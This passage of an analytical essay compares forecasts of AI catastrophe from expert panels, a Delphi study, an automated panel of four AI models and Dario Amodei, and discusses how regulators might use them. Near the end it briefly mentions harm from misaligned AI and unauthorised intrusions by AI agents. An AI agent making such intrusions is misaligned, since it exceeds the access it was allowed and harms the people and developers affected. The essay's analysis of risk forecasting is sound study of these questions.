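Forecasters can skip the individual steps and estimate the chance of a catastrophe directly. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports answers to similar questions from a panel of human experts and from the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which takes the median answer of four leading AI models. It also cites a personal estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study in which 272 experts assessed 24 AI risks. The experts gave 18 of these risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years.

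| Forecast | Outcome | Period | Probability | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute's experts | AI catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity | To 2030 | 0.3% | 1 in 1,500 |
| Institute's experts | Same | To 2050 | 2% | 1 in 1,200 |
| AIRO | Same | To 2030 | 0.47% | 1 in 900 |
| AIRO | Same | To 2050 | 6% | 1 in 390 |
| Saeri and colleagues, highest of 24 risks | Over 1 million deaths, $100 billion of losses or comparable harm | Late 2025 to late 2030 | 21.5% | 1 in 21 |
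| Amodei, as the institute reports it | Human extinction | "Next few decades" | 25% | 1 in 100, if that means 30 years |

Much of the gap between the Delphi figures and the institute's lower ones comes from the Delphi study's broader definition of catastrophe. The institute's threshold, the death of a tenth of humanity, is more than 800 million people, about 800 times the number of deaths that Saeri and colleagues counted as catastrophic. In the Delphi study, an event could also qualify without killing anyone if it cost $100 billion, roughly the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Some outcomes, such as the global collapse of democracy, had no numerical threshold.

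The 24 figures also overlap. The same AI-assisted biological attack, for example, could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be 85%. If all the categories described the same few events, that chance could be as low as 21.5%, the highest single figure. Saeri and colleagues warn that their figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies, and that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across the 10% threshold.

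They also report the panel's mean, which a few very high answers can dominate, as with the pipe experts, while AIRO reports a median.

Some of the disagreement remains after these adjustments. The institute's experts and AIRO give similar figures for 2030, but AIRO's figure for 2050 is three times the experts'. The four AI models' estimates range from 1.5% for Claude Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The models' estimates for other dangers also differ from the experts'. The experts put the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 4.2%, with AI accounting for about half of that. AIRO's estimate is 8.5%, with AI accounting for about 70%.

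Amodei's estimate is even further from the experts'. If the institute has paraphrased him correctly, the gap is wider still, because he was estimating the chance of extinction and the experts were estimating the chance of a far less severe outcome, the death of one person in ten. To be consistent, he would have to give that lesser outcome at least a 25% chance, five times the experts' figure for the whole period to 2100.

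Nobody yet knows which of them is right. The institute argues for trusting AI forecasters on the grounds that a model matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark in July 2026. But the benchmark can only score questions that already have answers, and doing well on those is limited evidence of skill at forecasting an unprecedented event decades away. The four models in AIRO are also among the systems whose risk they are estimating.

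### What a regulator could do with them

A regulator could not use any of these figures to license a particular model, because they cover the whole industry and don't isolate any one developer's share of the risk. But it could use them to judge whether the disagreement matters to a given decision. AIRO's forecast for the following 12 months, the lowest annual figure available, is 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000. In the survey that Koessler and colleagues cited, the loosest limit for an accident killing 1,000 people was 1 in a million a year. Even AIRO's forecast is 100 times that limit, for a disaster about 800,000 times as large. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that the forecast is still a guess, even if it exceeds the limit. But a developer that wants to claim its industry is as safe as others would need better evidence than anyone has published.

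Comparisons between forecasts by the same panel are more useful than the absolute figures. When Saeri and colleagues asked their experts to assume that governments and companies took practical precautions, the number of risks above 10% fell from 18 to 5. The remaining five, which included dangerous capabilities and weapons, are reasonable candidates for stronger measures. The exact ranking is less informative, because the top risk's 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4% overlaps those of the risks just below it.

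AIRO also examines how the risk would change if AI advanced faster than expected. Each model forecast the level of a standard index of AI capability in March 2027. When the model assumed that the index would reach the 75th percentile of its forecast, its estimated risk of catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of about 1.4. A regulator could decide in advance to review its rules if the index reached that level.

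These panels might be most useful for forecasting smaller events. AIRO already forecasts harm from misaligned AI, but its thresholds, such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion of damage, are so high that the forecasts may never be tested. A regulator could instead ask how many unauthorised intrusions by AI agents developers will discover in the next year, then give more weight to the forecasters who came closest, as Cooke does with his seed questions. The regulator would need an honest count to score the forecasts, but the American state laws do not require developers to report most intrusions in which nobody is hurt.
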